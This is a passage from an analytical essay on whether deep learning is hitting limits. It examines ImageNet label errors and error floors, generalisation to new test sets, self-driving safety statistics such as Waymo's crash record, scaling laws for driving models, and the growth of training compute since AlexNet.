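Vasudevan and colleagues used a set of photographs for which an earlier team had recorded several valid labels. The vision transformer made 676 apparent mistakes on this set. Five of the researchers examined each one, discussed every disagreement, and decided that 298 were not clear mistakes, which left 378. Greedy Soups, which averages the parameters of several trained networks, had 249.

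The best human labeller scored 97.4% on 1,000 of the same photographs, and Greedy Soups scored 98.6%. With so few images, each score has a margin of error of up to one percentage point, so the model's lead could be due to chance. The labeller was slightly better than the model at objects (99.0% against 98.8%) and clearly worse at plants and animals (95.4% against 98.4%).

This method can only raise a model's score, because the panel never looked at photographs on which the model and the official label agreed. Volkov and colleagues relabelled everything, so they also caught cases in which both were wrong. Their figures imply that such cases make up nearly 3% of the photographs for EVA-02, the most accurate of the ten models they tested. These cases explain some of the gap between 91% and 98%, and stricter labels and harder photographs probably explain much of the rest. The true error of today's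 best models probably lies between these results, but the range is so wide that the official 9% is a poor guide to it.

### Models that learn the labelling mistakes

If 12% of the official labels are wrong, a person who named every photograph correctly would have a top-1 error of at least 12%. The best models have an error of about 9%. They can get below 12% only by matching the official label on some photographs where that label is wrong.

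Of the 4,150 photographs that show something from the 1,000 classes but have the wrong official label, EVA-02 predicts that same label for at least a third. It can learn to do so because the training images came from the same process, in which the label usually depended on the search term that had found the picture.

Beyer and colleagues found the same pattern with labels that are correct but arbitrary. Photographs in the class "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, which are both ImageNet classes too. A model that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the official label about 30% of the time. NoisyStudent matched it 71% of the time, so it had learned which of the valid labels the labelling process tended to produce.

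Gains on the official labels have therefore become a poorer guide to real gains. Among the models that Beyer and colleagues tested, each extra point of official accuracy came with 0.86 points of corrected accuracy in the weaker half, but only 0.51 in the stronger half.

Northcutt and colleagues report a larger reversal on the photographs with a clearly wrong label. NASNet ranked first of 34 models by the official labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. However, a ResNet-50 had chosen the flagged images and suggested the alternative labels, which gave similar models such as ResNet-18 an advantage. On the whole validation set, correcting the labels barely changed the ranking.

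The best test of whether vision itself has improved is to look only at photographs whose official label is among the valid ones. The results of Volkov and colleagues give these errors:

| Model | Error on official labels | Error where the official label is valid | Error on all corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 12.9% | 6.7% | 11.8% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 10.2% | 4.2% | 9.5% |
| EVA-02 | 8.7% | 3.2% | 8.6% |

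From the first model to the last, official error fell by a third, error on the photographs with a valid label fell by more than half, and error over all the corrected labels fell by only 27%. The last two figures differ because of the photographs with a disputed label, on which all three models are right only about a third of the time and the stronger models do no better than the weaker ones. The models may have learned the wrong answer from the training set, or the annotators may sometimes be mistaken. Either way, results on these photographs mostly reflect disagreement about labels, so the middle column better measures whether models recognise what is in a picture.

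Many real mistakes remain. Vasudevan and colleagues judged that about 40% of the vision transformer's 378 errors were "major", meaning obvious to a person who knows the classes, such as labeling pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. They collected 68 photographs on which at least three of four strong models had made a major error. Greedy Soups, one of the four, got 19 right. The fully trained version of CoCa got 42 right, although its official accuracy was only 0.1 points higher. The comparison favors CoCa because the researchers chose photographs that Greedy Soups tended to get wrong, but it shows that two models with nearly the same score can make quite different mistakes.

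### Do the gains carry over to new images?

Thousands of researchers have used the same MNIST and ImageNet test images for years, keeping the designs that scored well. Some of those designs may suit only those images, in which case the curve would overstate progress. This could hide an even sharper slowdown, but it can't explain why a curve goes flat.

A nearly ideal check exists for MNIST because its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000. Yadav and Bottou worked out how the original images had been cropped and resized, and used this to recover the other 50,000, which nobody had been able to tune a model on.

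| Model | Error on the usual 10,000 digits | Error on the 50,000 recovered digits |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Committee of three networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Error was consistently somewhat higher on the recovered digits, but the models ranked in almost exactly the same order, and the same model was best on both sets. Comparing two models on a heavily reused test set is safer than trusting their absolute scores, because luck with particular images affects both models alike. In Yadav and Bottou's example, a comparison between 200 and 170 errors remains valid even when it is one of more than 4,500 such comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the margin around a single error rate of 2% has grown to half a percentage point, which is too wide to separate the same two models.

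No spare ImageNet test images existed, so Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new ones. They took photographs from Flickr that dated from about the same period, gave online workers the original instructions, and selected 10,000 images, now known as ImageNetV2. Every model did worse on them, by 11 to 14 percentage points for most networks. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, the 152-layer ResNet from 78.3% to 67.0%, and the best model of the time from 82.9% to 72.2%. The relation was close to a straight line:

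$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

Later models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than earlier ones did, and each point gained on the old images came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones. The progress was therefore real. If reuse of the old images had caused the drop, later models should have lost more, since they had benefited from more rounds of tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and they could almost reproduce the old scores by selecting the easiest pictures from their pool. Beyer and colleagues cite later work that traced the drop to a statistical bias in how the new images were selected.

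In *Evaluating machine accuracy on ImageNet*, five human labellers scored within one point of their original accuracy on the new photographs, while every model lost 5 to 8 points, even when any valid label was accepted. Models are evidently more sensitive than people to small changes in the kind of picture, a mild form of the problem called distribution shift.

Wrong labels may also contribute to the drop. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 new photographs have a wrong label. They counted the cases where two very different models agreed with each other but not with the label, then subtracted the number they would expect among correctly labeled photographs, based on the original set. But if the new photographs are harder, the two models will also share more mistakes, and the estimate will be too high.

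Extending the straight line beyond the models it was based on, which reached at most 83% on the old photographs, CoCa's 91.0% would correspond to about 81% on the new ones. Vasudevan and colleagues provide a direct but rougher figure. Their vision transformer made over 900 apparent errors on the new set. They examined 100 of these and found that 53 were genuine, which suggests an error rate of at least 5%, compared with 2.1% on the old photographs by the same method.

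ObjectNet is a harder test, with everyday objects photographed in varied and often unusual surroundings. It has 18,574 images of objects that are also ImageNet classes. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and SigLIP2-g, a model trained on images with captions, give the same answer for 11,916 of them, and 91% of those shared answers match the label. Each model therefore gets at least 58% of the 18,574 images right, and its true score may be much higher.

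A harder test doesn't always have more room for improvement. Researchers often build one by collecting images that existing models get wrong, which also brings in images with wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of 10,980 images collected this way, about half of them from ImageNet. Of the ImageNet photographs with a clear new annotation, 32% had no correct label. A curve on that benchmark would also flatten early, far below 100%.

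### Where the effort went

A score can also stop rising because fewer people try to raise it. Since the contest ended, the largest training runs have gone into general-purpose models. GPT-5.4 scores 72.5% on the official labels (leaving out photographs with no valid class), roughly the same as a VGG network from 2014. This does not mean that image recognition has got worse, because GPT-5.4 was not made to choose among these 1,000 labels. It also gains 5.1 points when the labels are corrected, while EVA-02 gains almost nothing.

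However, according to Volkov and colleagues, top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is still the most commonly reported result in visual recognition, and nearly every paper that proposes a new vision network reports it. Most of those papers compare networks of moderate size and don't try to set a record. Lack of effort may therefore explain why nobody has trained an ImageNet classifier with $10^{26}$ FLOP, but it is a poor explanation for the small gains among the many networks that researchers still train on ImageNet.

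### What a floor leaves unexplained

There is still a good argument for a slowdown. A floor under the error explains the last few points of the curve, but improvement already took a lot of compute when error was far above any plausible floor. For example, bad labels can't have had much to do with the amount of compute needed to get from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101.

We can calculate how much of the flattening an error floor could explain by subtracting an assumed floor from each model's error and working out how much compute it took to halve the remainder. The floor can't be higher than 8.9%, because a model has reached that error.

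| Assumed floor | AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | ResNeXt-101 to NoisyStudent | NoisyStudent to CoCa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 times | 23,000 times | 30 times |
| 5% | 14 times | 750 times | 5.5 times |
| 7% | 11 times | 180 times | 2.8 times |
| 8.9% | 8.5 times | 44 times | 1.3 times |

In the step to NoisyStudent, each halving of the error multiplies the compute by an enormous factor. A floor of 7% reduces that factor more than a hundredfold, but even the highest possible floor leaves it about five times as large as in the previous step. The exact ratio means little, because the compute figures are upper limits and much of NoisyStudent's compute went to 300 million extra pictures. Still, no floor makes the factor the same in all three steps, and in the first two it is at least eight.

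The rebuilt test set supports the same reply, because progress on it was slow even though models had plenty of room to improve. The best model of 2018 still got 28% of the new photographs wrong. Between the 152-layer ResNet and that model, error fell by only 16% on the new photographs, compared with 21% on the old ones.

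## How low must error be for a self-driving car?

A car doesn't crash each time its software mislabels a picture, so the death rate of human drivers can't be converted directly into the image error rate a self-driving car needs. American drivers travel about 91 million miles for each road death, and converting that into an error rate per camera image gives a figure roughly ten billion times lower than the best error on ImageNet. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reports 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, and its fleet grew while the best ImageNet error stayed near 9%.

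### The human record

NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator, estimates that 36,640 people died in traffic crashes in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, the company's safety data page, gives national totals for 2022 of 5.9 million crashes reported to the police, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. The injury rate below is for 2013 and comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

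| Event | Year | Rate per 100 million miles | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2025 | 1.10 | 91 million |
| Reported injury | 2013 | 77 | 1.3 million |
| Police-reported crash | 2022 | about 185 | 540,000 |
| Vehicle in a police-reported crash | 2022 | about 330 | 300,000 |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless fleet's crash rate is based on its own miles and its own crashed cars, so it should be compared with the last row. Comparing it with the row above would make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

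The true human rates are higher than the table shows, because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, by NHTSA's estimate. The target for self-driving cars also changes over time. Deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles were better designed, but the rate has not improved since.

### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as people. In the simplest case, the cars never kill anyone. If $F$ is the probability of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is $(1-F)^n$. Once this chance falls to 5% for a car with the human death rate, a clean record of that length is fairly strong evidence that the car's own rate is lower:

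$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3}{F}$$

At a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, $n$ is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Real cars will sometimes kill people, and then the distances grow much longer. Chance alone makes a count of $x$ deaths vary by about $\sqrt{x}$, so estimating the rate to within 20% takes $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles. To show that a car is safer than people, one also has to allow for an unlucky run of crashes. If the human rate is $H$ and the car's true rate is $\lambda$, the distance is

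$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{H - \lambda}\right)^2$$

where 1.645 sets the confidence at 95% and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of succeeding.

| What the cars have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
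| Rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not show their cars were safe through test driving alone before selling them, and would also need simulation and other methods.

The figure of 11 billion miles depends heavily on the assumption that the car is only 20% safer than human drivers. If it were 80% safer, 572 million miles, about a twentieth of the distance, could be enough to show that it was safer. Over that distance, human drivers would cause an average of about 6.3 deaths at the 2025 rate, and the chance of two or fewer would be less than 5%. For the safer car, that chance would be 87%.

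The calculation also assumes that nothing is known about the car beforehand. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, describes an alternative that measures how much safe driving adds to people's prior confidence. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a new car has a tenth of the human death rate, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it has twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the 10% falls to 1.4%. If she had started with even odds, the chance that the car has the higher rate would still be 11%. The same miles therefore justify more confidence for someone who already had good reasons for it, though strong claims remain hard to prove, according to the message.

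### From images to crashes

The argument for a slowdown needs a link between these rates and the error of an image classifier. The simplest way to make one is to treat each camera image as a test question and each wrong answer as a death. At 30 mph a car takes two minutes to drive a mile. If its camera takes ten images a second, it sees 1,200 images a mile, so one death per 91 million miles is one per

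$$9.1 \times 10^7 \times 1{,}200 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{11} \text{ images}$$

The best ImageNet models get about 9% of images wrong. To go from there to one error in $1.1 \times 10^{11}$ images, error would have to halve about 33 times:

$$\log_2\left(0.09 \times 1.1 \times 10^{11}\right) \approx 33$$

Even at the lowest estimate, in which each halving of the error takes about 30 times the compute, 33 halvings would take about $10^{49}$ times as much compute as CoCa, the ImageNet record-holder of 2022, so if the conversion were right, nobody would ever build a driverless car.

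### Why the conversion fails

Most of the mistakes that ImageNet counts would do no harm on a road. A model loses a point for confusing two breeds of terrier, but a driver only has to know that there is a dog ahead, where it is and which way it is running. Even with today's networks, far fewer than 9% of a car's images would contain a dangerous mistake. We can't work out how many fewer from the ImageNet score, because it counts confusing two breeds the same as missing a child.

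The car also takes many images of the same object. Suppose it hits a pedestrian only if it misses her in 20 images in a row, or two seconds of driving. If it missed her in 9% of images and the misses were independent, the chance of 20 misses would be $0.09^{20}$, or about $10^{-21}$, and driving would have been solved years ago. But successive images are nearly identical, so whatever hides the pedestrian in one, such as low sun or an unusual coat, is likely to hide her in the next. If a miss in one image always meant a miss in all 20, the chance would be the full 9%. Correlation between images therefore raises the chance of 20 misses by an unknown factor between 1 and about $10^{20}$.

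Driving software can make up for some missed detections by tracking each object over time. If a cyclist was there a tenth of a second ago, the software can assume he is still there even if one image fails to show him. This works well for brief lapses but doesn't help with an object that the software never detected.

Additional sensors are more useful because they fail for different reasons. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and radar with radio waves, so either can detect a solid object that the camera has failed to recognise. If a camera and a lidar each missed one obstacle in a thousand, and their misses were independent, only one in a million would escape both. But heavy rain affects both, so the real gain is smaller.

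A car can also slow down when its predictions are uncertain, while an ImageNet model has to give an answer for every picture. Braking gives the car time to take more images and makes any collision less severe. But a car that often stops for nothing holds up traffic and is more likely to be hit from behind.

Driving is also harder than the image calculation suggests because of distribution shift, and because a car can see everything correctly and still drive badly. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes a traffic simulator, gave an open-source driving program called Autoware Universe the exact positions of everything around it and the state of the traffic lights. In about 6,000 test episodes, the program still crashed once every 240 miles, more than 2,000 times the human rate. Commercial systems are presumably far better, but the result shows that perfect perception doesn't guarantee safe driving.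 The image calculation leaves out planning altogether.

### One nine at a time

Engineers often express reliability in nines. A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Per mile driven, human drivers have almost eight nines of reliability at avoiding deaths and between five and six at avoiding police-reported crashes.

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead the computer-vision team for Tesla's driver-assistance system, called progress in self-driving a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and in his view each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before. This would explain why cars could drive themselves in demonstrations many years before anyone could ride in one without a driver.

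Karpathy's rule is much more optimistic than a power law. If each nine takes a constant amount of work, a team of constant size cuts its failures tenfold at regular intervals. Under a power law, each nine takes a constant *multiple* of the previous compute. If halving the error takes 30 times the compute, each nine would take about 80,000 times as much compute as the last. Karpathy was describing a whole engineering effort, in which people find a class of failures, collect examples of it and fix it, so there is no reason to expect the two rules to agree. His rule is a practitioner's impression, and he offered no measurements to support it.

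He also thought that self-driving was far from finished, since even Waymo had few cars and they didn't yet pay for themselves. The fleet has grown quickly since then. It had covered 100 million driverless miles by July 2025, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), and it drove about 100 million more in the first half of 2026. This growth answers his point about scale, but mileage doesn't show whether the cars are profitable.

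### The trouble with counting disengagements

When Piekniewski forecast an AI winter in 2018, there were few driverless miles to study, and he judged the industry by disengagement reports. A disengagement occurs when a test car returns control to the human driver, or when the driver takes over. California requires companies that test self-driving cars there to report disengagements every year.

Counting disengagements made some sense at the time. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015 and had 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries. Kalra and Paddock note that this was too little driving to draw any conclusion about injuries or deaths. Disengagements were far more common than crashes, so they gave at least a rough measure of how often a driver needed to take over.

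But a disengagement is a poor stand-in for a crash. A cautious safety driver takes over even when the car would not have crashed, so comparing disengagements with human crashes makes the cars look much worse than they are. Developers can replay an incident in simulation to find out whether the car would have crashed, but the result depends on the company's own simulator and judgement. The disengagement rate also depends on where the company tests. A company can halve its rate by moving to quieter roads, and will seem to have got worse if it seeks out difficult junctions. The reports also don't cover services with nobody at the wheel, which matter most.

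### Waymo's crash record

Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million miles without a human driver. With so few events, the true rate could have been from 0.2 to 7 per million miles, a range that includes the human rate of 3.3. By the end of June 2026, the company had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates below are for vehicles in crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

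| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo, or in the human driver's own car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that NHTSA requires of every company running driverless cars. The benchmarks come from police records in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. The weighting matters because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city.

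The injury benchmark also includes an upward correction for crashes that people don't report. The correction is uncertain and varies from place to place, but without it the reduction would still be about three quarters. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks have no such correction, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

Chance adds little uncertainty to the comparison for injury crashes, but more for serious-injury crashes. Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected from the benchmark. If the benchmark is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%. For serious-injury crashes, the counts are about 3 and 58, and the interval is about 85% to 99%. Results from a single city can be misleading. In June 2026, Waymo reported no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only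 about 1.2 over the same distance, so a driver no better than average would have a 30% chance of having none.

It is not yet known whether Waymo's cars also reduce deaths. At the 2025 national death rate, Kalra and Paddock's simplest test requires 272 million miles, almost exactly what Waymo has driven. But the test also requires that nobody has died, and Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries because it says it hasn't driven enough miles to judge deaths separately. The national rate would also be the wrong benchmark, as it includes freeways, country roads, lorries and motorcycles. If Waymo's cars reduce deaths by 80% too, they would probably need about 570 million miles to show it. At the current pace of over four million miles a week, they would reach that total around the end of 2027.

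These are Waymo's figures about its own product, but outsiders can check much of the work because the company publishes the crash identifiers and mileage, and its researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that their first such comparison, at 7.1 million miles, showed 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that a later one, at 56.7 million miles, showed 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes.

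*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human driving, using reports from every company that files them. The comparison doesn't require mileage data. If driverless cars avoid intersection crashes especially well, those should make up a smaller share of their crashes than of human drivers' crashes, and they do. This supports the pattern in Waymo's results but can't confirm the overall crash rate.

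### A better driver than whom?

The benchmark is the average for all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Sober, attentive drivers would do better, but researchers can't calculate their crash rate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, according to figures cited by Kalra and Paddock. If the share were as high for serious injuries, removing those crashes would reduce the benchmark from 58 to about 34, still far more than Waymo's 3.

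Waymo's cars are also newer than average, and modern cars have automatic brakes and other aids. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that accounted for this, using insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Compared with all human-driven vehicles, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared with only the latest generation of human-driven cars, it had 86% and 90% fewer, so new equipment explains very little of the gap.

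A driverless taxi is also empty on its way to a passenger, so nobody inside can be hurt. This probably accounts for some of the reduction in injuries. But airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.

The types of crash are more revealing than the total:

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
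| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 |
| With motorcycles | 43 | 8 |

Waymo's cars do very well with pedestrians and cyclists, the road users that a car with poor vision would be most likely to hit. Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, including those in which another driver hits the Waymo. The reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers has barely changed, from 80% at 7.1 million miles to 82% now. One possible reason is that driverless cars in ordinary traffic also have an error floor, made up of crashes that other drivers cause.

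Broader counts of incidents show a less certain trend. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that incidents per million driverless miles in the United States fell from about 9.4 in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, but it extrapolates the whole industry's mileage from Waymo's. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found a slight fall in California between 2020 and 2024 that chance could easily explain. It counted incidents, including near misses, from several places but divided them by miles driven in California alone. Both estimates are weaker guides than the crash comparison, and neither uses comparable data over time.

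### Where the record stops

All of this evidence comes from surface streets in five warm or mild metropolitan areas with hardly any snow. The data exclude freeways because Waymo has driven too little on them. In August 2026, Waymo was about to begin driverless tests on freeways in Dallas and had announced plans to operate without drivers in Denver, which has snowy winters. Good results there would be better evidence against the worry about unfamiliar conditions than another 100 million miles in Phoenix.

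In uncommon situations, a Waymo can also contact a remote human agent for more information about its surroundings, which the company says is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. The crash record therefore reflects a whole system of software, sensors, remote staff and carefully chosen service areas. This matters for the argument about deep learning because a company can make up for some of a network's unreliability with staff and sensors instead of improving the network.

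Crash rates can also miss faults that have not yet hurt anyone. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its fleet's software after some of its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which NHTSA was already investigating. Because every car runs the same software, they can all make the same mistake in similar situations, whereas a human who drives past stopped school buses is only one driver among millions. But a single software update can correct the whole fleet, which is not possible with human drivers.

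Tesla's service would be a more direct test of image recognition, since its cars rely on cameras and have no lidar. It started in Austin in June 2025 with a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat, ready to stop the car. These supervised miles can't be compared directly with Waymo's, because the employee may prevent crashes the software would have caused. Waymo's record shows that cameras together with lidar and radar are good enough for some cities, but it doesn't show whether cameras alone would be.

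### Does more compute make a better driver?

The best public evidence is *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), in which Waymo researchers trained 84 transformers on records of 5.6 million miles driven by human safety drivers. The networks received the positions and speeds of nearby road users over the past five seconds, the layout of the road and the state of the traffic lights, but no images. From these they had to predict how up to eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The task tests the planning side of driving, which the ImageNet comparison ignores.

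The networks had between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, and the largest compute budget was more than 100 times the smallest. Prediction error fell roughly as a power law in compute. As with Google's vision transformers, the curve flattened at the largest compute budgets, and a power law plus a constant fit much better than a power law alone. Baniodeh and colleagues don't know whether the constant reflects the unpredictability of traffic. They suspect that it comes from their limited data, the overlap between training examples, and the basic description of each scene.

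They then tested whether better predictions make a better driver. After brief extra training to follow a planned route, each network drove a simulated car among other road users for 30 seconds at a time. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled much further or much less far than the human driver had. The number of failures fell steadily as training compute grew, and a curve with a constant again fit the results better than one without.

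This was a welcome result for Waymo, because earlier studies had often found that networks with better predictions did not drive better. Those studies compared networks of different designs, whereas this one changed only the scale. But the result can't be converted into crashes per mile. Most kinds of failure in the test are differences from human driving rather than collisions, and the simulator is only a model of traffic. Baniodeh and colleagues also caution that their range of compute is too narrow to establish a power law for driving performance.

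The networks are also small. At a given compute budget, the best network for this task has about a fiftieth of the parameters of the best language model and trains on correspondingly more examples. The largest runs took roughly $10^{20}$ FLOP, which is less than a hundredth of CoCa's total and far below the limit set by the world's supply of computing. Small networks suit a car, which must make decisions many times a second on its onboard computer.

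Data may be the tighter constraint. In this study, the best use of ten times the compute is to train a network about four times as large on nearly three times as many examples. Most miles are uneventful, so more examples of driving straight ahead add little. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding rare situations improved driving models more than adding randomly selected driving. That experiment also found power-law gains from more data, while *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) reports that another study found gains roughly proportional to the logarithm of the amount of data.

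Other people's driving can supply some of the training examples. When Baniodeh and colleagues trained networks only on the road users around the Waymo, the networks learned to predict how the Waymo would move. Ten miles of watching others were as useful as two to three miles of demonstration by a safety driver. A large fleet sees many other cars, so it gathers useful data faster than it would from its own driving alone.

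### What driving does to the third premise

The argument's third premise was that safety-critical uses need error far below today's. This was reasonable in 2018 as a claim about crashes, which must be very rare, but mistaken as a claim about benchmark error. Waymo went from one million driverless miles to 271 million without any large fall in the best ImageNet error, because safe driving depended much more on sensors, tracking, planning and rare examples than on naming objects in photographs.

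A narrower version of the premise is still plausible. Nobody has yet shown that driverless cars cause fewer deaths, or that they can cope with snow, freeways and unfamiliar cities as well as they cope with Phoenix. A car with cameras alone may also need much better vision than one with lidar. Each of these may require cutting error by another factor of ten or more. But there is no evidence so far that the compute needed for those cuts follows the ImageNet curve.

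## Can training compute keep growing exponentially?

Training compute can probably keep growing about fivefold a year for a few more years. By around 2030, however, that pace would require an implausible share of the world's economic output unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. The compute used in the largest training run doubled about every five months from AlexNet in 2012 to early 2025. In 2022 and 2023, several writers forecast that this growth was ending, but companies then raised their spending enormously.

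### Thirty doublings in twelve years

In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published the best-known estimate of how fast training compute was growing. They worked out the training compute of well-known systems from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, and found a 300,000-fold increase in about five years, or a doubling every 3.4 months. From 1959 to 2012 the doubling time had been about two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law.

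For AlexNet they multiplied chips, speed and training time, as Thompson and colleagues later did, but assumed that the two graphics cards did useful work only a third of the time:

$$2 \times (1.58\times10^{12}) \times (5.5 \times 86{,}400) \times 0.33 \approx 5\times10^{17}\ \text{FLOP}$$

In their own unit this is 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day, or $8.64\times10^{19}$ FLOP. A direct count of the network's operations gave them 0.0054, so the two methods agree well. (Hernandez and Brown's figure for AlexNet is about half as large because it counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation.)

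At the other end is Grok-3, a language model that xAI released in February 2025 and the first that Epoch AI put above $10^{26}$ FLOP. Its estimated total is $4.6\times10^{26}$, so the number of doublings since AlexNet is

$$\log_2\frac{4.6\times10^{26}}{5\times10^{17}} \approx 30$$

Thirty doublings in 12.4 years is one every five months.

The growth was far from steady. AlphaGo Zero used about $1.5\times10^{23}$ FLOP in 2017. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. That is only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero used. At the pace of the five years before AlphaGo Zero, the record would have risen several hundredfold by 2020. Growth then picked up again, and Grok-3 used about 1,500 times as much compute as that 2020 model.

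A trend line that ends on AlphaGo Zero is too steep, because that system's training compute was exceptional for its time. Sevilla and colleagues (2022) collected 123 milestone systems for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* and found slower growth in the deep-learning years than that line shows. The latest rate, in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, is based on the five largest language models at each date, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold growth a year.

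| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | from about 2010 to 2022 | about 6 months | 4 times |
| Epoch AI | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5 times |
| AlexNet to Grok-3 | 2012–2025 | 5 months | 5.3 times |

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, is a good comparison for AlexNet because Meta published the details of its training. The Llama figures below come from Epoch AI.

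| | AlexNet (2012) | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 | 16,000 | 8,000 times |
| Top speed of each chip (FLOP per second) | $1.58\times10^{12}$ | about $10^{15}$ | about 630 times |
| Training time | 5–6 days | 72 days | 13 times |
| Training compute (FLOP) | $5\times10^{17}$ | $4\times10^{25}$ | 80 million times |

The three increases multiply to about 66 million. The rest of the 80 million-fold increase comes from Llama's chips doing useful work about 40% of the time, compared with an assumed one-third for AlexNet's. On a logarithmic scale, half of the growth came from using more chips, a little over a third from faster chips and about a seventh from longer runs. Some of the extra speed came from less precise arithmetic, with Llama's chips using 16-bit numbers instead of the 32-bit numbers used for AlexNet.

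The faster chips also cost far more. AlexNet's gaming cards sold for about $500 each, while a modern data-centre chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. The total price of the hardware for a training run has risen from about a thousand dollars to hundreds of millions.

The growth can also be split by cost. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training the largest models rises 3.5-fold a year, and that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold growth a year, almost exactly the growth in compute. Rising spending accounts for about three quarters of it (again on a logarithmic scale). The split is approximate, and an older estimate in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put the growth in cost at only 2.4-fold a year.

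Thompson and colleagues were therefore right that much of the growth in compute came from higher spending. If budgets stopped rising, compute would still grow, but only as fast as the price per computation fell.

### Forecasts of an early end

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, who wrote CSET's analysis in 2022, thought that a slowdown "may have already begun". Given how little the record had moved between 2017 and 2020, this was a reasonable suspicion. They gave three reasons:

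- Training had become very expensive.
- The supply of AI chips was limited.
- A very large model has to run on many processors at once, and the traffic between them causes jams that are hard to manage.

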